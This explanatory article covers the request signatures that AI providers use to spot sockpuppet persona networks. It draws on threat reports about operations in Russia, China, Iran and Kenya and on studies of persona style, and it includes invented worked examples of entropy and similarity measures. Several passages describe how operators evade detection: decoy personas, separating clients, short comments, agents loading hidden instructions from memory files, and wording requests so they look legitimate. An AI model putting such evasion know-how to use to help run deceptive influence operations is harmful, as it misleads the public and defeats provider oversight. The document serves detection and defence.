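# Request signatures of sockpuppet persona networks in language-model usage

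## What a fake account network asks of a language model

A sockpuppet is an online account presented as belonging to a person who does not exist or did not write its posts. A persona network is a set of sockpuppets that one operator, whether a person, a firm or a government office, runs and presents as unconnected people. Such networks are a standard tool of influence operations, which are efforts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the maker of the Claude models, describes a typical case in which a hundred accounts pose as ordinary citizens of one country and all push the same political view for a week. Social networks call the offence coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that accounts work together while misleading others about who they are.

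Running a hundred fake personas takes a lot of writing, and operators now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of it. The provider, the company that serves the model, receives their requests. Its investigators look for request signatures, which are patterns in prompts, outputs or usage that are more common in persona-network work than in ordinary use. They need patterns because almost every individual request could also come from an honest customer.

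### The writing behind the accounts

Stoic, a political campaign firm in Israel, used a model for most of the usual tasks. According to OpenAI's case study *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), the firm asked for fictional personas with short biographies that varied by age, gender and location. It also asked for articles and comments, which fake accounts then posted on Instagram, Facebook and X. Some of those accounts replied to the operation's own posts, probably to suggest an audience. As the work changed, accounts that had been posting about Canada switched to the United States, India or the Histadrut, an Israeli trade union organisation. OpenAI found little if any engagement from anyone outside the network.

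Operators ask for translation when they and their audience do not share a language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. Russian-speaking users used ChatGPT to translate articles into Argentinian Spanish, and other users in the network generated comments on them. The same people also used the model to manage their staff. One user in Pakistan pasted in instructions requiring 20 posts a day from every fake account and a daily progress update, and asked for help carrying them out.

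Those updates belong to a fourth kind of work, after profiles, posts and translation. Operators with a client or a superior need reports to show results. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that a Russian operation the company exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports.

### What the provider sees and what the platform sees

A provider can see a user's prompts, any documents pasted or uploaded with them, the model's outputs, the account's registration details and the times of use. Two hacking cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) show how this information can be useful. In one, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In the other, a cluster of Korean-language accounts was used in narrow time windows that fitted East Asian time zones. Each account was used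 for one speciality, such as browser extensions or server configuration, and on its own could have passed for a freelance programmer's account.

The provider does not see where the text goes or who reads it. Anthropic writes that its visibility ends once an operation is live, and OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) says that the company does not always know how people distribute what its models generate. The provider also does not see the work that operators do with other tools. In *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN that a Chinese law enforcement official kept something like a diary of a covert campaign in ChatGPT, while other tools produced much of the campaign's content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes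 users who asked for social media posts to promote a supposed think-tank, but the articles on the think-tank's website did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

A platform, the social network or site where the text appears, has roughly the opposite view. It knows when each account opened, where its managers log in, whom it replies to and how many people viewed its posts, but not what instruction produced the text. One Facebook page in the Argentinian campaign claimed an editorial address in Argentina, while Facebook's settings showed its administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* describes a persona presented as an American freelance writer, whose Instagram account was in Iran according to Instagram's own data.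 A provider that saw only the persona's articles could not detect that contradiction.

A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X under six different accounts. Their views ranged from 57 to over 150,000. OpenAI had received one request from one customer, but on X the tweets appeared to come from six people with similar opinions, one of whom had more than 600,000 followers. OpenAI could match the wording but could not confirm how the text got from its user to those accounts.

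Sharing between companies fills some of the gap. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes operators as coming to AI companies after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts, but before publishing anything. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a group of websites it attributed to a covert Iranian operation. OpenAI used that report to find related ChatGPT accounts, and saw that the same people were writing content for X and Instagram. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before. OpenAI and Meta also each saw part of the Stoic operation. Meta counted 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

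### The gray zone and the four levels

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that a "meaningful share of threat activity" falls into a "gray zone" of prompts that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website. The phrase does not specify how large that share is. Because of this ambiguity, the company looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

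Refusals alone do not solve the problem, because a model can refuse only the requests it recognises as harmful. ChatGPT declined when the Chinese official asked it to plan a campaign against Japan's incoming prime minister, but it edited his periodic status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

A pattern can appear in a single request, a conversation, an account, or a group of accounts. For example, a user might type "write a friendly comment about electricity prices" and add that the writer should be someone who runs a small bakery. The request is harmless, and plenty of real bakers might make it.

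Later in the conversation, the user asks for the same comment from a retired nurse, then a student, then a father of three, each version ending with the same complaint about the same minister. Fewer people ask for that, though a novelist or a teacher of rhetoric might. At the third level, the provider looks at a month of the account's use. The user sends the instruction every weekday morning with a new headline, and on Fridays asks for a table of comments by region. The user could still be an advertising agency.

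The provider then compares accounts and finds six others that were opened in the same week, use the same instruction with the same misspelling, "electrcity", are active at the same hours, and each cover one region. Coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation, but the accounts could still belong to an honest agency with seven employees. The prompts may never be enough to tell which, because providers' rules forbid deceiving people about who is speaking, and that deception happens on the platform where the text is posted.

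Real cases resemble the invented one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably in China, whose users prompted in Chinese for short English comments claiming that data centres were raising ordinary Americans' power bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted the comments beside links to genuine news stories. In Kenya, Anthropic found a user who ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50, many praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs. This user was less careful than the operator in the example and told the model outright to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comment, an instruction that is suspicious even in a single conversation. The same template was also used, word for word, to advertise retail brands.

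The fourth level is sometimes absent, because accounts at the provider do not correspond to personas on the platform. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X to one Claude account, which it linked to a French advertising agency. In Bangladesh, it found one man rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in fixed batches. A search for groups of similar Claude accounts could have found only the Bangladesh operation.

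### The public record and its limits

In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five influence operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and Stoic's. Anthropic published its first case, a firm selling political influence through fake personas, in the spring of 2025. By that October, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including hackers and scammers. The reports of 2026 are longer and describe more elaborate operations. They covered the Chinese official's diary in February and the Russian think-tank with the copied articles in August, and in September Anthropic described nine operations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that on 8 October OpenAI announced bans on a second Russian think-tank, whose local staff in Latin America apparently did not know who they worked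 for, and on an Iranian group that placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

Most of these reports grade operations on the Breakout Scale. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories by how far their material spreads. In Category One, the material stays in one community on one platform. In Two it crosses either platforms or communities, and in Three it crosses both. In Four it reaches mainstream media, and in Five celebrities or politicians amplify it. In Six it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

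None of the five operations of May 2024 rose above Category Two, while OpenAI put the Latin American think-tank in Category Five, the first it had placed there. That grade is a poor guide to what the model contributed, since the think-tank's own staff appear to have produced most of its original content. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale was made for campaigns that seek virality and reveals little about personas that work by building relationships. Companies apply it loosely: Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos. OpenAI is also grading its cases with a scale invented by Ben Nimmo, who is now its principal investigator.

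A larger weakness is the choice of cases. The companies select and describe the cases themselves, and they can include only operations that somebody found. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified, and OpenAI called its October 2024 collection a sample. Several cases began with a tip from outside: OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the Kenyan activity, and a group of researchers on the Wagner mercenary company led it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Other operators revealed who they were. The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. A careful operator who never explained himself to the chatbot would be much harder to find, so the published signatures probably overrepresent talkative and careless operators.

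Outsiders can check part of what the companies claim. Posts, web domains and platform settings are often public, and in Stoic's case both Meta and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had identified activity from the same network. But the provider keeps the prompts and decides what to quote. Providers can also have a stake in the subject. OpenAI depends on the data centres that the Chinese comments attacked, and it linked a second cluster in that report to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT.

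The operators' own records call for the same caution. CNA reports that in the Russian case of October 2026, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions internal reports that inflated the campaigns' effect through misleading calculations. Even an accurate record of a guilty account doesn't show how many innocent customers make the same requests in the same way, and without that number nobody can say how strongly a signature indicates a sockpuppet network.

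## Requests for persona profiles and backstories in bulk

An account needs a name, a biography and a picture to pass for a person, and an operator can request all of these for a whole network in one message. Suppose an operator wants 20 personas for a campaign against a road toll. The operator states the number and then lists slots for the model to fill, such as age, town, job and family. The operator also asks for a biography of no more than 160 characters, the limit on X, and a text prompt that an image generator can turn into a profile photograph. Each persona gets a posting voice, so that one writes in lower case and another overuses exclamation marks, and the last slot is for the persona's opinion of the toll.

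Threat reports usually describe such requests only in a phrase, so the details of what they contain come from several cases. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that operators had generated nicknames and biographical notes for social media accounts, according to RTVI's *Создатель ChatGPT обвинил Россию в проведении «тайных операций влияния»*. In a later case that OpenAI calls VAGue Focus, users writing in Chinese generated text that matched the biographies of X accounts for three supposed organisations, one of them a "Visionary Advisory Group". The users elsewhere described these organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. A 2025 case, in which one operator ran more than a hundred personas through Claude, included picture prompts and political views assigned to the personas.

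### Keeping a hundred personas consistent

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran fake accounts for clients. The operator used Claude to create personas for over 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political alignment, and to keep them consistent across both sites. Claude also drafted replies in a language that suited each persona, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

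Claude also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts, in line with the client's political aims. Anthropic considered the operation the most novel misuse in its report for this reason. A decision to like a post leaves no wording for an investigator to search for on X, as a comment would. The provider, however, has a long run of similar judgements about other people's posts, each made for a different persona.

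The model can make those judgements only if it is given each persona's politics. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, a minor outlet's summary of the case, mentions a system that tracked each persona's activity and changing political stance in JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields. Such a record might hold a name, a country, a party leaning and the last few posts. An operator who pastes it into every new request gets the same character back, even if the model has no access to earlier conversations. The field labels stay the same when the persona and topic change, so a provider can look for them, but games developers store their characters in the same way.

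The personas promoted moderate positions that supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed that any state was involved. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users but none of their posts went viral, and the operator apparently preferred long-running contact to sudden popularity. The number of users measures how active the personas were, but not whether anyone believed them. Anthropic did not name the operator or the accounts in its public summary, so outsiders have little to check.

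By 2026 some operators no longer included the persona in their requests. They used agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and can keep files between sessions. Anthropic describes one such operation, which it links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its members shared an agent platform where each workspace had its own long-term memory files. Over time they added banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection, and the agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session.

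One persona in that operation impersonated a living activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows were unaware of the impersonation. The users did not need to request a biography because he already had one. The agent loaded most of its instructions from its files, so a provider that examined only what the users typed would have missed them.

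### Personas without an order for profiles

Sometimes a persona is a single word in a prompt. The Chinese operators behind "Data Center Bandwagon", OpenAI's name for a campaign about data centres and electricity bills, also targeted Chinese people living abroad. For these readers they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT for messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, to speak about the failures of US policy. OpenAI thought this was a new tactic, in which invented members of the public try to steer what a real influencer talks about.

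Each of these personas had to last for only one message. OpenAI does not say how many there were or mention a request for profiles. The users did ask for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and they had ChatGPT edit work reports that recommended credible personas with a daily life. OpenAI believes the users belonged to the social media team of a private technology company with provincial government clients. It found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

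ChatGPT refused the same users' requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. OpenAI reports no refusals of their requests for messages from invented mothers and clerks, which did not need to include insults.

In the operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles under the names of only seven invented journalists. Moise (2026), in *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană*, names them as Ervin B. Hoskins, Noah Lamington, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ericka Feusier, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson. Some had accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X. ChatGPT wrote the biography of one persona, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, so OpenAI may never have seen a request for a biography of the other six.

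Most of the requests concerned the articles. An operator prompted ChatGPT in Persian to check an English draft against a publication's submission requirements and suggest edits. Once the edits were approved, the operator asked for an email pitching the piece to the editor. Freelance writers routinely make the same requests. CNA reports that the articles OpenAI found ran in about a dozen outlets from July 2025 to October 2026. One article reached the Port St. Joe Star, a local paper in Florida, through a commentary service called PeaceVoice. According to Digital Trends, the paper's publisher told the Washington Post that he had not checked the writer's identity because the paper had worked with PeaceVoice for years.

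OpenAI put the articles in Category Four of the Breakout Scale. The operators also requested comments that looked like readers' reactions, and these usually drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the Russian and Iranian cases, stories placed in established outlets also appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. A detector that flagged only requests for 50 or 100 personas would therefore have missed one of the more successful persona operations on record.

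Outsiders can check more of this case than of the 2025 one, because the articles and several profiles were public. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. But nobody has publicly identified the operator. OpenAI said the activity looked like an influence campaign for hire, and Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* notes that the findings do not establish that the Iranian government directed the work.

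### Honest orders of the same shape

Other requests for invented people ask for most of the same details as the request for 20 opponents of a toll. A novelist might ask for the inhabitants of a village, with their jobs, grudges and ways of speaking, and a games studio might need several hundred such characters. Marketing teams write descriptions of typical customers, often with an invented name, an income and a stock photograph, and software developers fill unfinished apps with invented users.

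Researchers request personas in far larger numbers, so volume alone doesn't identify a sockpuppet network. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories based on real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with the participants' own. In 2024, researchers at Tencent AI Lab built PersonaHub, a collection of about a billion short persona descriptions derived from web text. They used the descriptions to get varied training data from a model, for example by asking for a maths problem that a particular kind of person might pose.

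Requests for details needed to run an account are a better sign of a sockpuppet network than requests for many personas alone. A survey researcher needs a respondent's age and education but doesn't need a username, a biography cut to 160 characters or code that logs in to X. When several of these appear together, the user probably wants working accounts. A developer testing an unfinished app is an exception, because realistic test profiles also need usernames and short biographies, though not logins to another company's platform.

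Concealed authorship matters more because it makes a persona a sockpuppet. Readers of a novel know that its characters are invented, and a marketing team's imaginary customer normally stays inside the company. A provider has to infer from small clues that readers will be deceived. In Bogus Bylines, users who wrote in Persian and hid their location behind VPNs requested pitches written as if by Western journalists. A translator or legitimate ghostwriter might send similar requests, but rarely for seven people with no traceable past.

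An operator who openly asks for a large set of fake people may get a refusal. Anthropic says that Claude declined to generate fake personas on a large scale for a Chinese operation that was tracking and recruiting Uyghurs in Syria. Operators might try to avoid a refusal by leaving out the purpose and making the request look like a legitimate one.

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, the honest and dishonest uses are hard to tell apart even after an investigation. In June, Anthropic banned an account, labelled GTG-54009, whose user was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora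 or rural).

The same user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas meant to pass as supporters and opponents of the Iranian regime. Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts and concluded that the user was probably building a stock to use later. An S2T brochure described by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories in 2023 gives this some support. It offered fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, where an account with a history of plausible posts would be easier to trust.

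However, a caption in the same report places the account names in a "synthetic training corpus" and adds that Anthropic did not assess them as having been used. The accounts may therefore have been invented to train a system that sorts people by politics. Such a system needs labelled examples from both camps, in the languages its targets write, and invented users with known politics would supply them. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic had grounds for the ban either way, because its policy prohibits profiling dissidents. But the case is weaker evidence of a sockpuppet network than the number 255 suggests, since Anthropic does not report that any of the accounts posted.

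### Measuring agreement among personas

The opinion slot allows a rough calculation. In information theory, entropy measures how varied a set of labels is. If *p*ᵢ is the share of personas that hold opinion *i*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If each of the 20 personas in the toll campaign has a different job, the entropy of their jobs is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, the highest value possible for 20 personas. If all 20 oppose the toll, *p* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy of their opinions is 0 bits. If ten support it and ten oppose it, the entropy is −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1), or 1 bit.

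| Personas against the toll | Personas for the toll | Entropy of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 19 | 1 | 0.29 bits |
| 17 | 3 | 0.61 bits |
| 15 | 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 10 | 10 | 1 bit |

A batch of personas is suspicious when their jobs vary widely but their opinions are all the same, because the operator has varied everything except the point of the campaign. The immigrants, students, mothers and clerks in Data Center Bandwagon fit this pattern, since they all wanted the same former policeman to criticise America.

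How suspicious a value of 0 is depends on what real people think. If 60% of the public opposes the toll, 20 people picked at random will all oppose it about once in 27,000 tries. If 95% oppose it, all 20 will oppose it more than a third of the time. Some honest users also want personas that agree. A novelist may be writing about a village united against a dam, and a campaign group may want to rehearse its arguments on 20 imaginary supporters.

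The result also depends on which opinion the provider counts, so the provider has to guess the campaign's subject before it can calculate anything useful. Bad Grammar, one of the Russian operations that OpenAI reported in May 2024, wrote English comments in the voices of Americans with different political views. According to RTVI, the comments discussed immigration, economic trouble and the news of the day, often to question American support for Ukraine. These personas would look like a divided public if the provider sorted them by party, even though many of them would agree about aid to Ukraine.

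An operator can also add decoys. Making three of 20 personas supporters of the toll raises the entropy from 0 to 0.61 bits, even if those three rarely post. If the 17 opponents each request ten posts a day and the three supporters request one each, the entropy calculated over posts is only 0.13 bits. Calculating entropy over posts therefore helps detect decoys that rarely post, but not an operator who has both sides post equally often.

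Some operators have a commercial reason to do that. Suppose a firm runs the 20 personas for two clients, a toll company and a motorists' lobby, and each client pays for ten. Together the personas score 1 bit, the same as a balanced set of simulated survey respondents. A provider that can tell which persona serves which client can score each group separately and find 0 bits in both. The 2025 influence-as-a-service operator kept separate sets of narratives for its clients, which might have made this separation possible. According to Anthropic, the French advertising agency with the invented news sites had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. Anthropic's investigators could not confirm who the clients were.

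Other operators write for both political sides without any sign of a second client. The Iranian operation that Microsoft exposed in August 2024 produced content for supposed conservative and progressive news outlets, according to Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* adds that the operation also posted comments about fashion and beauty, possibly to seem authentic or to attract followers. These comments express no political opinion, so the measure does not count them.

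Ten invented supporters and ten invented opponents of the Iranian government have an opinion entropy of 1 bit, whether the user wants them as training data for a classifier or as fake members of two Telegram groups. Dividing the personas by opinion does not help, because the members of each group then all agree and the entropy is 0 bits, as it would be in an honest survey divided the same way.

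## Requests for one message in many voices

An operator who has invented 20 opponents of a road toll might ask the model for 20 casual comments for them to post, each under 200 characters and written as a different person, all claiming that the toll will ruin the shops on the high street. The mood and personal details change from comment to comment, while the claim stays the same. The operator wants a reader who scrolls past several of them to think that unconnected neighbours happen to agree.

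OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes such requests from ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users often asked for a specific, large number of comments with a short character limit and a colloquial tone. OpenAI mentions these instructions in a passage on Chinese-language material, which attacked the United States and Israel and harassed Chinese dissidents. The same users generated English comments against American tariffs and technology policy, but OpenAI does not say whether they requested those the same way. It quotes no prompts and gives no batch sizes. Most of the posts it found on X had little or no visible engagement.

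OpenAI's June 2025 report describes the return of an Iranian operation that Microsoft had exposed in 2024. Its users asked in Persian for tweets in English or Spanish, usually a dozen at a time. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted the tweets. Each topic had a fixed position, such as support for Scottish independence. The Kenyan user who requested exactly 50 tweets at a time worked in a similar way.

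A batch of comments can also serve as evidence for a later text. In an operation OpenAI named "Sneer Review", users generated dozens of critical comments in Chinese about *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. They then generated a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

"Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation in the same report, fits the pattern less well because its claim was not fixed. Its users generated comments for and against tariffs, and often produced such opposing material in one session. They posted the results on X and Bluesky under invented personas, some of them American veterans critical of the government. OpenAI thinks the aim was to exploit existing divisions. It gives no batch sizes or length limits. A provider would have to sort the comments by side before it found a repeated claim. Meta supplied the lead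 and had described the same operators in 2022, so the attribution does not depend on OpenAI alone.

### Measuring meaning against style

If a batch of texts makes one claim in many voices, the texts should be similar in meaning but different in style, and a provider can measure both.

For meaning, software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is

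cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A batch of *n* texts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a dozen tweets make 66 pairs. The batch's similarity of meaning is the average cosine similarity over all its pairs.

For style, the provider counts features that depend little on the subject. Three common ones are words per sentence, punctuation marks per 100 words, and function words per 100 words. Function words are words such as "the", "of" and "but", which hold a sentence together. The difference between two texts on each feature is divided by *s*, the typical spread of that feature among ordinary users, so that the three are comparable. The style distance between texts *i* and *j* is the average of the three results:

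d(i, j) = ⅓ Σₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| / sₖ

Suppose that three of the toll's opponents have the following invented values, and that the typical spreads are 5, 10 and 5.

| Supposed author | Words per sentence | Function words per 100 | Punctuation marks per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 6 | 40 | 20 |
| Nurse | 16 | 50 | 10 |
| Student | 11 | 30 | 25 |

The shopkeeper and the nurse differ by 10 words, 10 function words and 10 punctuation marks. Dividing these differences by the spreads gives 2, 1 and 2, so their distance is 5/3, or 1.67. The nurse and the student are 2.00 apart, and the shopkeeper and the student are 1.00 apart. The average distance is 1.56. If the cosine similarities of the three pairs are 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, the batch's similarity of meaning is 0.86.

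The next table compares this batch with three others, again with invented values.

| Batch of three texts | Similarity of meaning | Style distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toll opponents in distinct voices | 0.86 | 1.56 |
| Advertisements for a bus pass, aimed at parents, students and pensioners | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| A student's redrafts of one paragraph | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Toll opponents whom the model wrote in its usual style | 0.94 | 0.35 |

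The measure separates the distinct toll opponents from the student's redrafts, because the student keeps roughly the same style from draft to draft. It does not separate the distinct toll opponents from the bus-pass advertisements, or the student's redrafts from the toll opponents in the model's usual style. A student who asked for a formal version, a simple version and a speech would probably score much like the advertiser.

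The style half is unreliable for short texts. One extra function word changes the rate by 2 per 100 words in a 50-word comment, but by 10 per 100 in a ten-word comment, which is a whole unit on the scale used above. A Philippine marketing company that OpenAI caught in 2025 typically ordered comments of up to ten words. Comparing the style of two such comments would be close to guesswork. A provider can pool many posts by the same persona, but only if the operator labels them by persona.

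Similarity of meaning is also an imperfect signal, because embeddings tend to reflect a text's topic more strongly than its stance. For example, the embeddings of "tariffs protect our jobs" and "tariffs destroy our jobs" may lie close together. A session like those of Uncle Spam could score high on this measure, but so could a debating club's notes for both sides.

Researchers use similar measures for other purposes. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) averages the cosine similarity between generated tweets and a user's real ones to judge how well a model imitates that user. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which tries to make models' creative writing more varied, compares the distance between personas with the distance between texts by the same persona. If the shopkeeper's own comments lie 1.5 apart, a distance of 1.56 between the shopkeeper and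 the others is little evidence that the shopkeeper has a distinct voice.

### How different the voices are

The measure works best if the model can write in different voices. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each described along 26 dimensions, from age and political views to hobbies and physical appearance. The models wrote three self-introductions for each persona. The researchers measured seven linguistic features and calculated how much of the variation was between personas rather than among one persona's three texts.

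Differences between personas accounted for 17% to 51% of the variation, depending on the model. For all but one model, most of the variation was between texts by the same persona. Persona differences accounted for the least variation in the four models built for role play, at 17% to 28%. An operator using one of these models would get varied comments, but the nurse persona would not reliably sound like the same person from one day to the next. However, most of the models were fairly small, and writing an introduction is a different task from complaining about a toll.

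*LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that two models wrote on the same subjects while posing as conservative, left-leaning or neutral editors. The versions shared only 4% to 17% of their three-word sequences, but the cosine similarity of their function words was 0.96 to 0.98. The persona changed the wording but barely changed the grammar. Articles by different human writers might score almost as high, since the genre determines much of the grammar.

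Informal writing seems harder for models to vary convincingly. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five samples of an ordinary person's writing to imitate, and checked whether attribution software ranked that person among its top five guesses. The software did so for 87% to 93% of imitated news articles but only 26% to 36% of imitated Reddit posts. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. An operator's task is also easier than imitation, because an invented persona has no earlier writing to match.

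*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also describes chatbots as having recognisable default styles, but it cites earlier work in which prompted personas produced stylistically diverse texts. A provider therefore can't assume that a persona batch will have a high or low style distance, because much depends on the model and on how carefully the operator writes the prompt.

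### Tracing the voices to one source

If one model wrote all 20 comments, shared writing habits may reveal their common source. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models to write reviews in the style of 100 Amazon customers. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the customer's real reviews as another review by the same person would normally be.

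Five of the models succeeded in at most 3% of attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5%, largely by copying. With each of two prompts, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with 58 matches among the customers' own reviews.

Gupta and Ishihara then trained a classifier to attribute each review to one of the six models or to a human. It was right about 87% of the time, and simple word counts worked as well as a neural network's representation of style. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the most useful features. Several of them appear twice in the researchers' list, which suggests the classifier was partly distinguishing straight apostrophes from curly ones. An operator could remove that difference with a single search and replace.

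The reviews ran to 600 words or more, so 87% is probably too high for a 200-character comment. The figure also comes from a test where the classifier had been trained on writing from every source. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on book-length texts from ten models and found that the performance of existing methods fell by as much as 70% on authors not in the training data.

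Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify the model but not the operator. A provider already knows that its own model wrote the text. A platform might learn that 20 critics of the toll all used the same chatbot, but the same may be true of 20 honest critics. Different models can also produce similar comments. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites research in which different models converged on similar answers to the same question. This is compatible with the 87%, since models can make the same points while still differing slightly in spelling and word choice.

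Investigators need other evidence to connect the voices to an operator. While investigating the operation Tech and Tariffs, OpenAI found X accounts posting variations of the complaint that a leak of their ChatGPT data had harmed their lives. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the company had no requests to examine. It linked the accounts to the operation because they reposted its material and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. X appears to have suspended the accounts, which makes the link hard for outsiders to check.

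### Personas that are too consistent

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, kept each persona fixed and changed the subject instead. He wrote eight personas, each with an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an instruction, such as to disagree or be sceptical. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, while another was moderate, empathetic and motivational.

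The personas answered 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Four small models that can run on a user's own computer wrote two sets of replies, one to the original posts and one to the human comments that had changed the posters' minds. The models produced 11,520 replies and refused none of the requests. The target length was about 300 characters, but only about 29% of the replies came within 20% of it.

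A language model then graded the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the persona's style, tone and politics. The four models averaged between 3.9 and 4.4. Ideology scores typically varied across topics by only about 6% of the average. The personas became more partisan when they had to answer a counter-argument. The share of far-left and far-right replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

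Olejnik considers this consistency excessive and proposes it as a detection signal. An account that keeps the same stance and rhetoric whatever the subject would warrant scrutiny. But he reports no scores for human commenters, and many real people on political forums also bring every subject back to the same grievance. The grader was also a version of one of the four models that wrote the replies, so its scores may be biased towards the way it would write a sarcastic extremist itself.

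The result may be consistent with the unstable voices that Xiao and colleagues found, because they counted linguistic features, while Olejnik's grader judged attitude and manner. An invented nurse could oppose the toll in the same indignant tone every day while the length of her sentences varied at random. Stable opinions combined with an unstable style might be a better sign of a generated persona than either alone, although neither study tested this.

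Olejnik's signal is also more useful to a platform than to a provider. His models ran on local hardware, so no provider could have seen the requests. The finished replies would be visible only where the accounts posted them.

### Variants for honest reasons

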